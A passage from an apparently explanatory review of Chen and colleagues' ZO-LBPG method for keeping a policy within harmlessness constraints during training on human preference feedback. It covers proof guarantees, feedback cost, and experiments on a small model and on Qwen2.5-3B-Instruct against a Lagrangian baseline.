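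Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the main policies and the nudged ones satisfy every constraint throughout training, whereas Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee covers only the main policies. The final policy is also close to the best possible, under much the same assumptions as Ni and Kamgarpour's. The proof requires a known formula linking scores to answers, and if real evaluators respond differently, the confidence bounds may be wrong.

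For a policy with N parameters, the number of human judgements grows as ε⁻⁸ + N⁵ε⁻⁷. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading term, ε⁻⁸, does not depend on N. But that term is the larger one only when ε is below 1/N⁵, which is 1/32,768 for a policy with just eight parameters. At any realistic accuracy, the number of judgements depends heavily on the size of the policy.

Two experiments compared ZO-LBPG with a Lagrangian method that uses the same kind of feedback. In an artificial problem with six states and three constraints, about two thirds of the Lagrangian method's policies violated a constraint, while none of ZO-LBPG's did.

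The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. The learner could adjust only eight parameters, through a small add-on. Other models scored the responses, and simulated evaluators answered according to those scores. The results are averages over three runs, except those for the lowest slack.

| | ZO-LBPG | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| Policies over the limit | 0% | 43.5% |
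| Lowest estimated slack | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

ZO-LBPG stayed within the limit and gained a little over 60% as much helpfulness as the Lagrangian method. But its constraint covers only average harmlessness, and it needs far more feedback than people could supply. With 256 evaluators per question and 300 updates, one full run uses about 157 million judgements to adjust eight parameters.
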